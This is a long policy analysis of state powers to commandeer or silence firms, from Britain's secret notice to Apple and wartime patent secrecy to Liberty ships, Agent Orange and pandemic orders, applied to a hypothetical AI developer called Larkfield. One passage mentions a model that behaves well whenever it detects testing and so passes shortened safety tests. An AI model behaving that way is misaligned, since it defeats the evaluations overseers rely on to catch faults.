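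Later that month Apple stopped offering the feature to new users in Britain. In its announcement, Apple repeated that it had never built a backdoor or master key and never would. Fifteen categories of iCloud data remained end-to-end encrypted, but British customers could no longer extend that protection to the rest.

Apple also went to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, the court that hears complaints about surveillance. The government asked for the hearing to be held without any public sign of it. In *Apple Inc v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2025), the judges called that "a truly extraordinary step" and refused. On 7 April they also rejected the government's claim that naming the parties would damage national security. By then, two campaign groups, Privacy International and Liberty, had joined two individuals in filing a separate complaint.

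Because the government would neither confirm nor deny the notice, the tribunal planned to try the case on "assumed facts", which both sides would accept for the sake of argument. The hearing never took place. On 19 August Tulsi Gabbard, then the US director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand for access to Americans' data. On 1 October the Financial Times reported that the Home Office had issued a second notice in September. This notice reportedly covered only British users, according to Privacy International's *PI Apple TCN Challenge*. The tribunal then dismissed Apple's claim because circumstances had changed, and Apple had to file a new one in July 2026.

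Two members of the US Congress told the tribunal that, under the secrecy rules, Britain had let Apple brief the vice president, the attorney general and their staff but had explicitly forbidden it to discuss the matter with Congress. The judges heard arguments about secrecy in September 2026, excluding the campaign groups from one part of the hearing and both the groups and Apple from another, where a tribunal-appointed lawyer argued on their behalf (Investigatory Powers Tribunal, 2026).

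On 19 November 2026 the tribunal ruled that the parties may publicly confirm that Apple received a notice, though its contents remain secret for now. According to *Julian Milford KC, Christopher Knight KC and Raphael Hogarth in Apple case* (Crane, 2026), the judges inferred that the government had authorised officials to brief the press about the notice, and so had already departed from its own policy. They wrote that "anyone with even a passing interest in this topic" already knew about the notice.

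Nobody has yet ruled on whether the notice is lawful, and the parties expect a full hearing in the first half of 2027. *UK can't keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the tribunal can decide two of Apple's five grounds of challenge entirely in public. One is whether the power covers interception outside Britain. The other, which matters more for AI developers, is whether the government can use the power to regulate the security a company offers its customers.

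The government denies that it ordered Apple to weaken anything. A spokesperson told Martin (2026), in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*, that Apple had long helped the police with lawful requests and that the notice "simply requires that they maintain the ability to do so". The spokesperson added that decisions about public safety should be made by elected governments and judges, "not in the boardrooms of technology companies". That is a serious argument, and officials could also make it about an AI developer's usage policy. But British customers lost a protection that Apple still offers elsewhere, before any court had tested the order in a full hearing.

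Apple was also in an unusually strong position because it could give up one feature in Britain and keep the rest of its business there, and because the US government supported it. A British AI developer with its staff and servers in London would have no foreign government to appeal to and no operations abroad to fall back on.

### Secret directions to telecoms companies

Britain had an older and looser power under section 94 of the Telecommunications Act 1984. It let a minister give telecoms companies whatever general directions seemed necessary for national security or for relations with a foreign government. The minister had to consult the company but did not need a judge's approval.

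British governments used section 94 for years without telling the public. According to Statewatch's *UK*, the official overseer of communications surveillance reviewed the power in 2016 and counted fifteen directions in force for collecting communications data in bulk, and eight more to provide for emergency services and protect security personnel. He did not identify the companies. Later that year, the Investigatory Powers Tribunal held that the bulk collection had breached the right to privacy until the government admitted to it in 2015. The 2016 Act replaced section 94 with national security notices, which need a Judicial Commissioner's approval but impose the same duty of secrecy as the notice to Apple.

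### The European Union and France

The EU's Chips Act of 2023 created the closest European equivalent of an American rated order. If a severe shortage of semiconductors threatens critical sectors, the member states can declare a crisis on a proposal from the European Commission. As a last resort, the Commission may then send a priority-rated order to certain chip plants, mostly ones that have sought a special status or public money under EU rules. The plant must make the specified chips before its other orders, and its other customers cannot sue it for the delay. An AI developer could therefore have to wait longer for chips, but nobody could use the Act to demand its model.

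The EU did not declare a crisis during the most obvious test of its powers, in the autumn of 2025. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch government used a national law from 1952, the Goods Availability Act, to gain the power to block or reverse decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in the Netherlands. China responded by restricting exports from Nexperia's Chinese factories, carmakers ran short of basic chips, and the Dutch minister suspended his order in November. The case is a warning to any government that wants to commandeer a firm with suppliers in a rival's territory, and most AI developers have some suppliers there.

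France has a much broader power. Its 2023 military planning law lets the cabinet requisition any person, company, goods or services needed to meet a present or foreseeable threat to the life of the nation. The wording would cover the staff and data centres of Mistral, the Paris-based AI developer. The same law lets officials require defence suppliers to hold stocks and fill military orders first. In March 2024 the defence minister, Sébastien Lecornu, warned arms makers that he might use these powers to speed up missile production. No technology company is publicly known to have been requisitioned under the law.

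### Approval, silence and review

| Power | Who must approve an order | Whether the firm may speak of it | Whether a court can review it |
|---|---|---|---|
| China: duty to assist intelligence work | Article 7 names nobody | No | Not in any court independent of the Party |
| China: defence mobilisation | The legislature's standing committee and the president, for the mobilisation as a whole | Not about state secrets | Courts do not hear challenges to acts of state in defence |
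| Britain: technical capability notice | The home secretary and a Judicial Commissioner | Only with the minister's permission | Yes, in a special tribunal that can exclude the firm from parts of the hearing |
| EU: priority-rated order | Member states declare the crisis, and the Commission issues the order | Yes, apart from confidential details | Yes, in the EU's courts |
| France: requisition | The cabinet, or the prime minister alone in urgent cases | Usually, since the government normally publishes its decrees | Yes, in the administrative courts |

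The freedom to speak may matter most of the three safeguards, because the others depend on it. Nobody outside the telecoms companies could challenge the section 94 directions while they remained secret. A judge had to approve the notice to Apple in advance, but the public learned of it only because someone talked to a newspaper.

The British duty of silence also applies to each of the company's employees. If Larkfield received such a notice and one of its engineers concluded that the change would make the model unsafe, she could tell her managers but would need the home secretary's permission to ask an outside researcher about it.

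## What statistical studies of wartime direction and secrecy found

Most of the statistical evidence on how wartime direction and secrecy affect firms comes from the United States in the Second World War. The government rationed metals, told factories what to make and kept thousands of inventions secret. Its auditors and clerks kept detailed records, down to the hours of labour that went into a single ship.

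The effects of compulsion are hard to isolate in these records. Shipyards and aircraft makers mostly wanted the government's business, so their figures reflect sudden demand and haste more than coercion. The patent secrecy orders are closer to commandeering, because they bound firms that had not agreed to them and could not appeal.

### Manufacturing productivity

American factories produced far more in 1944 than in 1941. Total output can rise just because more people work longer hours, but many economists concluded that the war had made the factories more efficient. Conversable Economist's *How WWII Reduced US Productivity* (2023) distinguishes total output from productivity, which is output relative to the labour and capital used. The broadest measure of productivity, total factor productivity, divides output by a weighted combination of labour and capital. If a factory doubles its output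 by doubling both its workers and its machines, its total factor productivity has not changed.

Field (2023), in *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948*, calculated this measure for the whole manufacturing sector. It fell by 3.7 per cent a year between 1941 and 1944, and by 5.1 per cent a year between 1941 and 1945, so the same labour and machines produced almost a fifth less in 1945 than in 1941. In 1948, when factories were making civilian goods again, productivity was still below its 1941 level, after falling by an average of 1.4 per cent a year.

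Field mostly blames sudden changes in what factories made. Carmakers stopped making cars early in 1942, retooled for tanks and aircraft engines, and had to retool again when the war ended. Shortages did further damage, because managers who could not count on deliveries hoarded materials. Enemy action also cut supplies, most seriously when Japan captured the plantations that grew most of America's rubber.

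The wartime figures are open to dispute because statisticians need prices to add tanks to refrigerators, and wartime weapons had no ordinary market price. Field therefore relies most on the comparison between 1941 and 1948, but the economist Robert Gordon remains sceptical. There is also no American manufacturing sector that stayed out of the war to serve as a comparison, so the estimate includes the effects of everything that happened in those years, including rationing, conversion, the draft and the return to peace.

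### Aircraft plants under pressure

Ilzetzki (2024), in *Learning by Necessity*, found that government orders made aircraft plants more productive. He digitised archival records of American wartime aircraft production, down to the individual production line, and measured output in physical quantities instead of dollars, which avoids the problem of pricing weapons.

The military might have sent more orders to plants that were already improving, in which case the orders would not have caused the improvement. To address this, Ilzetzki used shifts in demand between aircraft with different strategic roles. If commanders decide they need more long-range bombers and fewer trainers, orders rise at the bomber plants regardless of how well those plants are managed. A change in productivity that follows such a shift is more likely to result from the orders.

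In slides on an early version of the study, Ilzetzki (2021) put the productivity gain at 0.2 per cent for each 1 per cent rise in demand. At that rate, a plant whose orders rose by half would get about 10 per cent more from the same inputs. The gains came mostly from plants that were already short of capacity. Plants with spare capacity used more of it, while full plants had to improve their production methods, send more work to outside suppliers and reduce absenteeism.

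This is good causal evidence, but it covers only one industry, whose customer wanted as many aircraft as possible. A count of aircraft also doesn't measure how well the workers built them.

### How both findings can be true

Ilzetzki followed production lines that were already making a particular aircraft, whereas Field's figures cover the whole sector, including the months when factories were converting and made almost nothing.

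For example, suppose a car factory produces $100,000 worth of goods a week. It closes for 20 weeks to convert to bombers but keeps its workers on the payroll. Over the other 32 weeks of the year, its weekly output climbs steadily from $60,000 to $110,000. An economist who studied only the bomber line would see output per worker rise by more than 80 per cent. Over the whole year, though, the factory makes about $2.7 million worth of goods instead of $5.2 million, so its output per worker falls by almost half.

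The gains on the bomber line may also have been short-lived. Field argues in *The economic consequences of U.S. mobilization for the Second World War* that most of what wartime workers learned was specific to one product. A riveter who had become very fast at assembling a bomber's wing had little use for that skill once the orders stopped, in some cases before Japan surrendered.

### Liberty ships

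The most famous example of wartime learning is the Liberty ship, a standard cargo vessel. Sixteen American yards delivered 2,580 of them in four years, and output per worker rose by about 40 per cent a year for three years. In 1965 the economist Leonard Rapping estimated that each time a yard doubled the number of ships it had built, its output rose by 11 to 34 per cent with the same labour and building berths. Another economist, Robert Lucas, later called the Liberty records the best evidence he knew about how productivity changes on the job.

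Rapping had no good data on the yards' equipment and treated every ship as equal in quality. Thompson (1997), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, checked both points in the records of the Maritime Commission, which ordered the ships, and the Coast Guard. He concentrated on Calship, a large yard in Los Angeles. Its first ship took 1.73 million hours of labour and 273 days to build, while its last Liberty ship took 475,000 hours and 48 days.

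Much of the difference came from equipment. The Commission's initial funding covered only about a third of what it eventually invested in Calship. As it ordered more ships, it also paid for more prefabrication buildings, stronger cranes and automatic welding machines, so the yard's experience and equipment grew almost in step. When Thompson estimated Rapping's equation for Calship, the coefficient on the number of ships already built was 0.30, and it was 0.34 when he used the money invested instead. With his method, Rapping could easily have attributed gains from better equipment to experience. Calship had also started its first twenty or so ships before the yard was finished, which made the hours spent on early ships look especially bad.

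The ships also became less reliable. On 16 January 1943 the tanker *Schenectady* broke almost in two while moored in calm water in Portland, Oregon. By June 1946, 103 Liberty vessels had suffered fractures that sank or endangered them, and another 291 had less serious ones. Calship built 306 standard Liberty ships, of which 63 eventually cracked.

Thompson tested whether ships built with less labour were more likely to crack. His model controlled for each ship's length of service, the date its construction began and a set of safety changes to the design in early 1943. For ships begun before those changes took effect, the predicted risk of a fracture rose from roughly zero to almost one in three as direct labour fell from 1.25 million hours to 350,000.

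Other records help explain why. Early in 1942 the American Bureau of Shipping, which coordinated safety inspections, told the yards that "early completion of serviceable ships is of greater national importance" than full durability. Some yards paid bonuses for fast work, and some welders earned them by filling joints with loose pieces of metal and welding over them. At Calship, some poorly skilled welders passed their qualifying tests with samples other people had made.

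At least ten ships had already suffered serious fractures before the *Schenectady*, but it was the first to break in view of a large city. The Maritime Commission then set up a board of investigation, which funded more than thirty research projects. The resulting design changes cut the predicted risk for the ships built with the least labour from about one in three to one in ten. The government had demanded speed, and it paid to fix the design once it could no longer treat the fractures as isolated accidents.

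The link between labour hours and fractures does not prove that haste caused the cracks. Automatic welding, which weakened some joints, spread through the yards at about the same time as the hours fell. Metallurgists later traced many of the fractures to steel that became brittle in the cold. In his 1997 draft, Thompson left almost none of the gain for learning to explain, but in the article he published in 2001, he attributed only part of it to equipment and quality.

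Lower quality accounts for only a small share of the labour savings. Thompson assumed that a serious fracture took 150,000 hours to repair and kept a ship out of service for two months, and that a lesser one took 50,000 hours and one month. On those assumptions, a one-in-three risk of cracking offsets about 33,000 hours of the labour saved on each ship, while Calship had cut the labour per ship by more than a million hours. Much of that saving came from better equipment, and the calculation leaves out the danger to crews. Even so, it helps explain why officials accepted a higher risk of fractures when submarines were sinking merchant ships faster than the yards could replace them.

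### Eleven thousand secret inventions

On 1 July 1940 Congress authorised the Patent Office to keep an invention secret if revealing it might harm public safety or defence. By the end of the war the office had issued about 11,200 secrecy orders, on roughly one in 25 patent applications. They covered radar, cryptography, synthetic rubber and many other technologies with civilian uses.

*The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross 2022) describes how officials chose which patent applications to keep secret. Patent examiners sent any application they thought bore on national defence to a special office, where staff from four agencies reviewed it. If any of the four recommended secrecy, the Patent Office issued an order. All four had to agree to lift an order early, which could take two to six months. The applicant received a standard letter that forbade disclosure on pain of a fine, prison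 and loss of the patent, and suggested offering the invention to the government.

Officials chose important inventions to keep secret. After the war, the secret patents received more than one and a half times as many citations as typical patents of the same type and year. A simple comparison between secret and open patents would therefore make secrecy look beneficial to inventions.

Gross used two comparisons to get round this. First, he compared secret patents with open patents of the same type and year. The open patents came from about 19,000 applications that officials had reviewed for secrecy but left open, 13,131 of which became patents. Second, he compared inventions that had been secret for different lengths of time. Officials cancelled nearly all the remaining orders on 30 November 1945, so an invention from 1940 could have been secret for five years and one from 1945 for only a few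 months. If secrecy itself did harm, the inventions from early in the war should have fared worst relative to their open counterparts.

A secret patent filed in 1945 was nearly 15 per cent more likely to receive a later citation than one filed in 1940, but only if its inventor had no research contract with the government. Patents that officials had reviewed but left open showed no such pattern. The gap was widest in citations from patents filed three or four years later and then faded, which suggests that secrecy delayed related inventions but did not permanently suppress the ideas.

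Secrecy also changed what firms chose to work on. Gross compared firms' patents before and after the war, based on the share of each firm's wartime applications that officials had made secret. For every ten-percentage-point increase in that share within a field, a firm became about 2.7 percentage points less likely to patent in that field in 1946–50. The effect was nearly as large ten years later. It was more than twice as large among small firms (those with fewer than 20 patents before 1940). Firms with government research contracts showed no detectable effect.

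The orders also kept products off the market. Gross searched the catalogues of Du Pont, the chemical company with the most secrecy orders, for 572 chemical terms that first appeared in the titles of wartime patents. A typical edition contained about a tenth of the terms from patents that officials had never reviewed. The 1944 and 1946 editions contained almost none of the terms from secret patents, but by 1949 the difference had disappeared.

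The policy seems to have worked as a security measure. Until 1945, new technical words from the titles of secret patents appeared in books and other patents no more often than other new words did. Their use jumped that year. A government could reasonably decide that keeping radar from Germany was worth some lost patents.

The study's main weakness is that it counts patents, and a firm can keep inventing without applying for any. Gross thinks some firms did less research, rather than just patenting less, because small firms reacted most, even though large firms would have found it easiest to switch to trade secrets. The Patent Office began printing citations only in 1947, so the citation figures miss the first few years of later inventions. Gross got similar results by tracking new words in patent titles, which do not have that gap. He could not establish the effect on American invention as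 a whole. The fields with the most secrecy grew quickly both before and after the war.

### Secrecy orders since the war

Congress made the system permanent in the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951. The patent commissioner must issue a secrecy order whenever the head of an interested agency decides that publication would harm national security, according to the Federal Register (2026). Under the U.S. Code, an order lasts one year, but the agency can have it renewed any number of times. In wartime, orders stay in force without annual renewal. The owner can now appeal to the secretary of commerce.

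The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*, which reproduces Patent Office figures, lists 6,471 secrecy orders in effect at the end of the 2024 fiscal year. The office issued 356 new orders that year, up from 125 the year before. The navy and air force requested most of the 356. A video, *Your patent sucks*, gives a more recent total of 6,543, which is consistent with the 102 new orders and 30 cancellations that *National Security and the Suppression of Invention* lists for 2025.

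Very few of these orders go to inventors with no connection to the government. The Patent Office recorded none on private inventors in 2024, and the video's count for 2025 is 18. If Gross's wartime pattern still holds, each order does less damage now than it did in wartime, because most orders now go to inventors who have a government customer.

The Act covers only inventions in patent applications. Larkfield could keep its model weights and training methods as trade secrets instead of patenting them, and never receive an order. To silence its researchers, the government would need another power, such as the secrecy terms of a classified contract.

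### Wartime research contracts

The contracts that seem to have protected some firms from the effects of secrecy came from the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), which paid companies and universities to work on military problems. In *America, Jump-started*, Gross and Sampat (2020) gathered data on all the inventions OSRD funded and studied what happened afterwards in the places and technologies that received the money.

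Gross and Sampat found that wartime research helped create clusters of technology firms across the country, bringing more high-tech start-ups and jobs. The effects lasted until at least the 1970s, which they attribute to firms and skilled workers attracting others to the same place. The OSRD's contracts also shifted American invention as a whole towards the technologies they funded.

The Office favoured strong laboratories, such as those at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and some of the places around them would probably have done well anyway. The lasting local growth is harder to explain this way, but it is evidence about the effects of large sums of public money, which the recipients took willingly.

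Contractors also worked under secrecy orders, but they had a customer who could use a secret invention, and they could ask permission to share it, especially with military suppliers. Small firms without contracts could not sell their inventions and were ordered not to discuss them. This suggests that secrecy does the most harm when the government silences people without paying them or giving them anyone to talk to.

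### Applying the results to AI

A priority order for Larkfield's existing service would resemble the aircraft orders that Ilzetzki studied. With the servers full, engineers would have a strong reason to find ways of running the model with less computing power, and they might well succeed. Meeting a demand for a special military version would be more like converting a car factory. Researchers would have to drop other work, possibly including alignment work, and what they learned might be of little use once the military stopped wanting that version. But software is easier to convert than a factory, and a good training method may carry over to the next model better than a riveter's skill carried over to peacetime work.

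The results on secrecy apply most directly to people outside the company. Gross found that longer secrecy reduced citations by other inventors but not a firm's citations of its own earlier patents, so his data do not measure compartmentalisation inside a firm. Independent alignment researchers, who depend heavily on what developers publish, are in some ways like the small firms without contracts. A temporary secrecy order may also harm them more, because secrecy delayed the average patent from 1940 by about two and a half years, and an AI developer may replace its best model several times in that period.

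In *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model*, Gross and Sampat warn against generalising too freely from the war to other settings. An especially important difference for safety is that a frontier developer releases a few models a year, each different from the last. Thompson could compare 306 ships of one design, built in the same yard, and see which ones cracked, but nobody could repeat his analysis on those models.

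Alignment failures may also be much harder to see than cracks. Before anyone counted the fractures, a badly welded ship looked like one that had taken fewer hours to build. If Larkfield cut its safety testing from eight weeks to two, its records would likewise show a faster release. A model that behaves well whenever it can detect testing might pass those two weeks of tests and years of ordinary use without an obvious failure. If the fault did appear, every copy of the model would have it, whereas most Liberty ships never cracked.

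## Companies under compulsory orders, from 1917 to the pandemic

Individual cases can show who inside a firm decided to refuse an order, fill it or seek one, which statistics on thousands of ships and patents cannot. But most of the best-documented cases ended in court or before a congressional committee, so they overrepresent orders that led to trouble.

### When every order comes first

In the autumn of 1917, American government departments could speed up a railway wagon by attaching a priority tag to it. They attached so many that about 85 per cent of the freight on one busy division of the Pennsylvania Railroad had priority. Wagons bound for docks and shipyards that had no room to unload them filled the eastern yards and blocked the coal trains. President Wilson took over the railways at the end of December, partly to clear the jam.

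Officials made the same mistake in the next war. *The Paradox of Planning* (Landon-Lane and Rockoff, 1996) describes a system that ranked military contracts from A-1 downwards. An official who rated every contract A-1 could not be blamed if one ran late. Contractors could rate the orders they placed with suppliers, and they also favored A-1. The rating soon became a mere "hunting license" for materials. In November 1941 the government split A-1 into ten grades, from A-1-a to A-1-j, and later added higher ones.

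Suppose Larkfield has 1,000 servers. At first only the navy has a top rating, so it immediately gets the 400 servers it wants. Then the army, an intelligence service and the energy department also obtain top ratings, and the four agencies together want 1,600 servers. Top-priority work that needs 600 servers now has to wait, and Larkfield's schedulers can no longer use the ratings to decide which work that should be. The army, expecting delays, books more servers than it needs and leaves some idle in case of an emergency. Larkfield's own safety tests get no servers because they have no rating.

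Allocation by quantity avoids this, because a central board can hand out only as many servers as exist:

| User | Servers wanted | Servers allotted |
|---|---|---|
| Navy | 400 | 300 |
| Army | 500 | 300 |
| Intelligence service | 300 | 150 |
| Energy department | 400 | 200 |
| Larkfield's safety tests | 100 | 50 |
| Total | 1,700 | 1,000 |

Each agency must now choose which of its jobs to drop. The board can also reserve servers for safety tests if a member suggests it.

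In November 1942 the War Production Board, which ran the American war economy, announced the Controlled Materials Plan to allot steel, copper and aluminium. Each agency submitted its needs, and the board compared them with the expected supply and gave the agency an allotment. The agency divided this among its contractors, who received numbers that worked like ration tickets and passed them down to their suppliers and finally to the mills. The plan started with seven agencies and had fourteen by August 1943, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Interrelated methods distribution materials and fabricated parts* (1943).

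Agencies still exaggerated their needs. For the last quarter of 1943, they asked for 27.5 per cent more carbon steel than the board expected the mills to make. The board cut the requests but allotted about 10 per cent too much, perhaps to keep the mills under pressure.

Historians long credited the plan with the surge in American weapons production that followed. Landon-Lane and Rockoff found from monthly figures that munitions output had already reached 86 per cent of its wartime peak when the plan became compulsory in July 1943. Copper production had peaked the month before. Agencies passed on only 93 per cent of the carbon steel they received that summer, which suggests that the tickets mattered little because metal was no longer very scarce. This is strong evidence that the plan did not cause the surge. It is weaker evidence against allocation in general, because the board introduced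 the plan after the worst of the shortage. A shortage of AI chips could last longer than the wartime metal shortage did.

American officials revived the plan in 1951, during the Korean War, to replace what Time called a "tangle of stopgap priorities". This left civilian manufacturers to scramble for the remaining metal. Top ratings can still work if officials keep them rare. In 2007 the defence secretary, Robert Gates, gave the higher DX rating to armoured vehicles that protected troops in Iraq from roadside bombs, which put their makers first in line for steel, as Schadlow describes.

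One danger of allocation is that whoever rations a material may start to judge how people use it. Gropman's history of American mobilisation describes a long quarrel over newsprint. Donald Nelson, the head of the War Production Board, limited how much paper each newspaper could have, but the army also wanted to stop newspapers from using their share for comic strips. Nelson refused, arguing that limiting a publisher's paper was one thing and "telling him what he may do with it is quite another". The army's supply chiefs also opposed making spare parts for coal-mining machinery, although the arms factories needed the coal. Officials who think this way might not see why Larkfield's safety tests should get 50 servers.

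### A retailer that refused

Montgomery Ward sold clothes, tools and household goods by mail and through hundreds of shops. Its chairman, Sewell Avery, objected to a contract clause that required union members to stay in the union until the contract ended. When the contract expired, the National War Labor Board ordered the company to extend it. Avery refused, and in April 1944 workers in Chicago went on strike.

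President Roosevelt ordered the seizure of the Chicago premises on 25 April. Avery would not leave his office, so two soldiers picked him up and carried him out. The government returned the premises within two weeks, after the union won an election there, but Avery still would not accept the board's terms. In December Roosevelt sent the army into Ward properties in seven cities. A district judge ruled that the president could seize only businesses engaged in production, and that a retailer was not one. An appeals court disagreed by two votes to one. The army left in October 1945, before the Supreme Court could decide the case.

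Avery would have ended the union's protection if the government had left him alone, because he had already done so. The seizure imposed the terms for a while but did not win over the management, which gave the army little help in running the business and still had Avery as chairman ten years later.

Nobody's safety depended on the outcome, so the case is useful mainly as evidence about open refusal. Avery could refuse because he sold mostly to farmers and other civilians and did not need the army's business. The army could keep the shops running because the clerks already knew their jobs. Officers who took over Larkfield would find far fewer people who could do the work, and those people could easily find jobs elsewhere.

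### Agent Orange

American forces sprayed Agent Orange over Vietnam to strip the leaves from forests where enemy troops could hide. It was an equal mixture of two weedkillers. Making one of them, 2,4,5-T, could leave traces of dioxin, which is extremely toxic.

By September 1966 the air force wanted more Agent Orange than all the plants in the country could make. In March 1967 the Commerce Department used the Defense Production Act to order Diamond, a chemical company, to deliver 30,600 gallons a month from its plant in Newark, New Jersey. The order took up the plant's entire capacity for 2,4,5-T, one of the herbicides in Agent Orange. Officials barred sales to private customers, controlled the supply of a crucial ingredient and told Diamond to treat production information as classified. A federal court concluded in *In Re "Agent Orange" Product Liability Litigation* that the government had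 in effect "commandeered" the plant.

Diamond had been selling Agent Orange to the military since 1961, so the order mostly changed how much it made and who could buy it. A smaller company, Thompson, had declined to bid. It accepted a contract only after the Pentagon threatened to use the Act, according to Route Fifty's *Supreme Court rules agencies need not protect contractors* (1996). In the oral argument for the Supreme Court's *Hercules, Incorporated, et al. v. United States* (1995), the companies' lawyer said that Mr Thompson had gone to the Defense Department and "begged not to have to do this". The lawyer was arguing for a client, but nobody disputes that the company had turned the work down.

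The manufacturers' own records weaken their later claim that the formula the government wrote was to blame for the dioxin in Agent Orange. Pratt (1983), in *In Re "Agent Orange" Product Liability Litigation*, compared the evidence on each company. From January 1966, the 2,4,5-T that Hercules made contained no measurable dioxin, apart from one test at 0.1 parts per million. Thompson's product had 0.1 to 0.3 parts per million, while samples from another supplier, T.H. Agriculture & Nutrition, had up to 4.1. Hercules had changed its process in 1965 after learning of the danger, and its product still met the military's specification. The order therefore did not force any company to make a contaminated product. It did increase the quantity produced, and it brought in Thompson, which had no testing facilities and whose president said he had not heard of dioxin until the lawsuits.

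The government and the companies each kept part of what they knew from the other. Military scientists had learned of dioxin's toxicity by the late 1950s, but much of that knowledge was classified. In March 1965 Dow, the chemical company with the best test for dioxin, invited Hercules, Diamond and a supplier, but not the government, to a meeting about the hazard. That June a Dow scientist wrote that the company hoped to deal with the problem before officials regulated the industry. Dow had not yet signed a contract for Agent Orange, so its silence came from an ordinary commercial motive rather than an order. In 1967 Dow told officials several times about risks to factory workers, but it did not urge them to set a dioxin limit until June 1970, after the military had suspended the spraying.

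Veterans began suing the manufacturers of Agent Orange in 1979. The companies settled in 1984 for $180 million, although judges thought the evidence that it had caused the veterans' illnesses was weak. The government has since agreed to compensate exposed veterans for a long list of diseases. Thompson had made about 2 per cent of the Agent Orange. It paid $3.1 million and said it spent about the same amount on lawyers, according to *Wm. T. Thompson Co. v. United States*. Hercules paid $18.8 million, although its Agent Orange contained almost no dioxin.

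Both companies asked the government to reimburse them. The Supreme Court refused by six votes to two in *Hercules, Inc. et al. v. United States* (1996). The majority accepted for the sake of argument that the government had compelled Thompson, dictated the specification and known more about the hazards. It still would not read an unwritten promise of repayment into the contract, because the law generally forbids officials to promise money that Congress has not provided. The Defense Production Act's liability shield did not help the companies either. In *Brief for the United States*, the government's lawyers, Days, Hunger and colleagues (1995), argued that the shield protects a firm only from customers whose orders the firm has delayed.

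The government contractor defence did protect manufacturers against veterans who had stayed out of the settlement. In Pratt's version, a company had to show that the government set the specification, that the product met it, and that the government knew at least as much about the dangers as the company did. Thompson passed the last test easily because it knew almost nothing about the dangers. Dow had studied them for years, and Pratt sent it to trial. Another judge soon reopened the ruling that had favoured Thompson, but the defence still gives a firm that makes a dangerous product to order an incentive either to tell the government everything it finds or to avoid looking for dangers.

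The defence has since narrowed. In April 2026 the Supreme Court ruled in *Hencely v. Fluor* that a contractor in a war zone is protected only when its conduct can count as the government's own, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor* (2026). If the navy ordered Larkfield to remove a model's refusals but let Larkfield choose the training method, Larkfield might well be liable for harm caused by that method.

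### Meatpackers who asked for an order

In April 2020 the coronavirus was spreading fast through American slaughterhouses, where people work close together in the cold, and local health officials had begun to close plants. On 28 April President Trump signed an executive order invoking the Defense Production Act to keep the plants open. The order looked like a clear case of the government commandeering private companies.

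The meat companies had asked for the order. The chief executives of Smithfield and Tyson came up with the idea on 11 April, according to FERN's *Meatpackers drafted Trump order on meat plants during Covid-19*, which describes the findings of a House inquiry. ProPublica reported that emails from the same inquiry show Tyson's legal department wrote the proposed order. The White House reviewed and revised the industry's text in less than a week. The Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis (2022), which ran the inquiry, had a Democratic majority, and the industry's trade body accused it of cherry-picking, but the emails and the draft are strong evidence that the companies sought the order.

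The president's order gave powers to the agriculture secretary, who is not known to have used them to issue a binding order to any plant. The order also did not automatically override state and local health authorities, but many companies acted as if it did and insisted that only the looser federal guidance applied to them, according to the inquiry's findings in SEJ's *Meatpackers Drafted Trump Order On Meat Plants During Covid-19*. In an exchange quoted in Agri-Pulse's *Meatpackers used USDA to keep plants open despite COVID threat*, a manager at one chicken company wrote that temperature checks were all the industry should be doing, and a lobbyist replied, "Now to get rid of those pesky health departments!"

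At least 59,000 workers at the five largest meatpacking companies caught the coronavirus between March 2020 and February 2021, and 269 died, according to the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis' *Coronavirus Infections and Deaths Among Meatpacking Workers at Top Five Companies* (2021). These figures are nearly three times as high as earlier estimates.

The order cannot have caused all of that. Some of those workers fell ill before it existed, and some caught the virus at home. German slaughterhouses had no such order, yet more than 1,500 workers at one plant tested positive in June 2020. The American companies wanted to keep operating even without the order, but it gave them a way to resist county health officers, which they had lacked. Without it, local officials would probably have closed more plants, or kept them closed for longer, but nobody has shown how many infections that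 would have prevented.

The companies also hoped the order would protect them in court. When families of workers who died at a Tyson plant in Iowa sued, the company argued that it had stayed open at the direction of federal officials, so the case belonged in federal court. A federal appeals court rejected that argument in December 2021, finding that federal officials had encouraged Tyson to keep operating but that this did not make the company an arm of the government.

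An AI developer could have similar reasons to ask for an order. Suppose Larkfield wants to sell the navy a model without its usual restrictions but fears a revolt by its researchers. An executive might quietly suggest that the navy compel the sale. She could then tell the staff that the company had no choice, and outsiders would believe the same. Only the emails would show that the company had asked for the order. The meat companies' emails came out because a congressional committee demanded them, but if the navy's order were classified, few people would know to ask for Larkfield's.

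### Spoiled vaccine in Baltimore

Emergent BioSolutions worked with the US government voluntarily. In 2012 the government agreed to help it equip a factory in Baltimore to make vaccines in an emergency. In June 2020 the government agreed to pay $628 million, mostly to reserve space there for Covid-19 vaccines. Emergent was soon making the active ingredients for two of them, Johnson & Johnson's and AstraZeneca's, in the same building.

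Early in 2021 the virus used in AstraZeneca's vaccine contaminated a batch of Johnson & Johnson's, and as many as 15 million doses had to be thrown away. Johnson & Johnson's own tests caught the problem, so none of that batch reached the public. Regulators then inspected the factory and found that Emergent had not properly cleaned it or trained its staff. Production stopped for months. House investigators concluded in 2022 that the factory's poor quality control had led to the destruction of nearly 400 million doses' worth of material. They also found that, shortly before regulators visited, staff had removed tags marking suspect batches.

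Much of this was the company's own fault. Inspectors had criticised its quality control before it made any large batches of Covid-19 vaccine, and a government manufacturing expert warned in June 2020 that the plant would need close monitoring. But the government was already relying heavily on the factory and had few others ready, so it went ahead. At the larger scale of production, a weakness that might earlier have ruined a few small batches ruined enough vaccine for a whole country. The demand for speed also led the plant to make two vaccines in the same building, where a single lapse in hygiene could mix them.

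Emergent wanted the work, so haste and weak management caused the harm, not compulsion. In April 2021 the government made the factory safer by ordering AstraZeneca's vaccine moved out and putting Johnson & Johnson in charge of making its own vaccine there. A state that depends on one supplier can still intervene for safety, though here it waited until the contamination was front-page news.

### Ventilators on time

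In March 2020 hospitals feared that they would run out of ventilators. Ventec, a small company near Seattle, made a good one but could build only a couple of hundred a month. In mid-March it began working with General Motors, and the two companies planned to build them at a GM electronics plant in Kokomo, Indiana.

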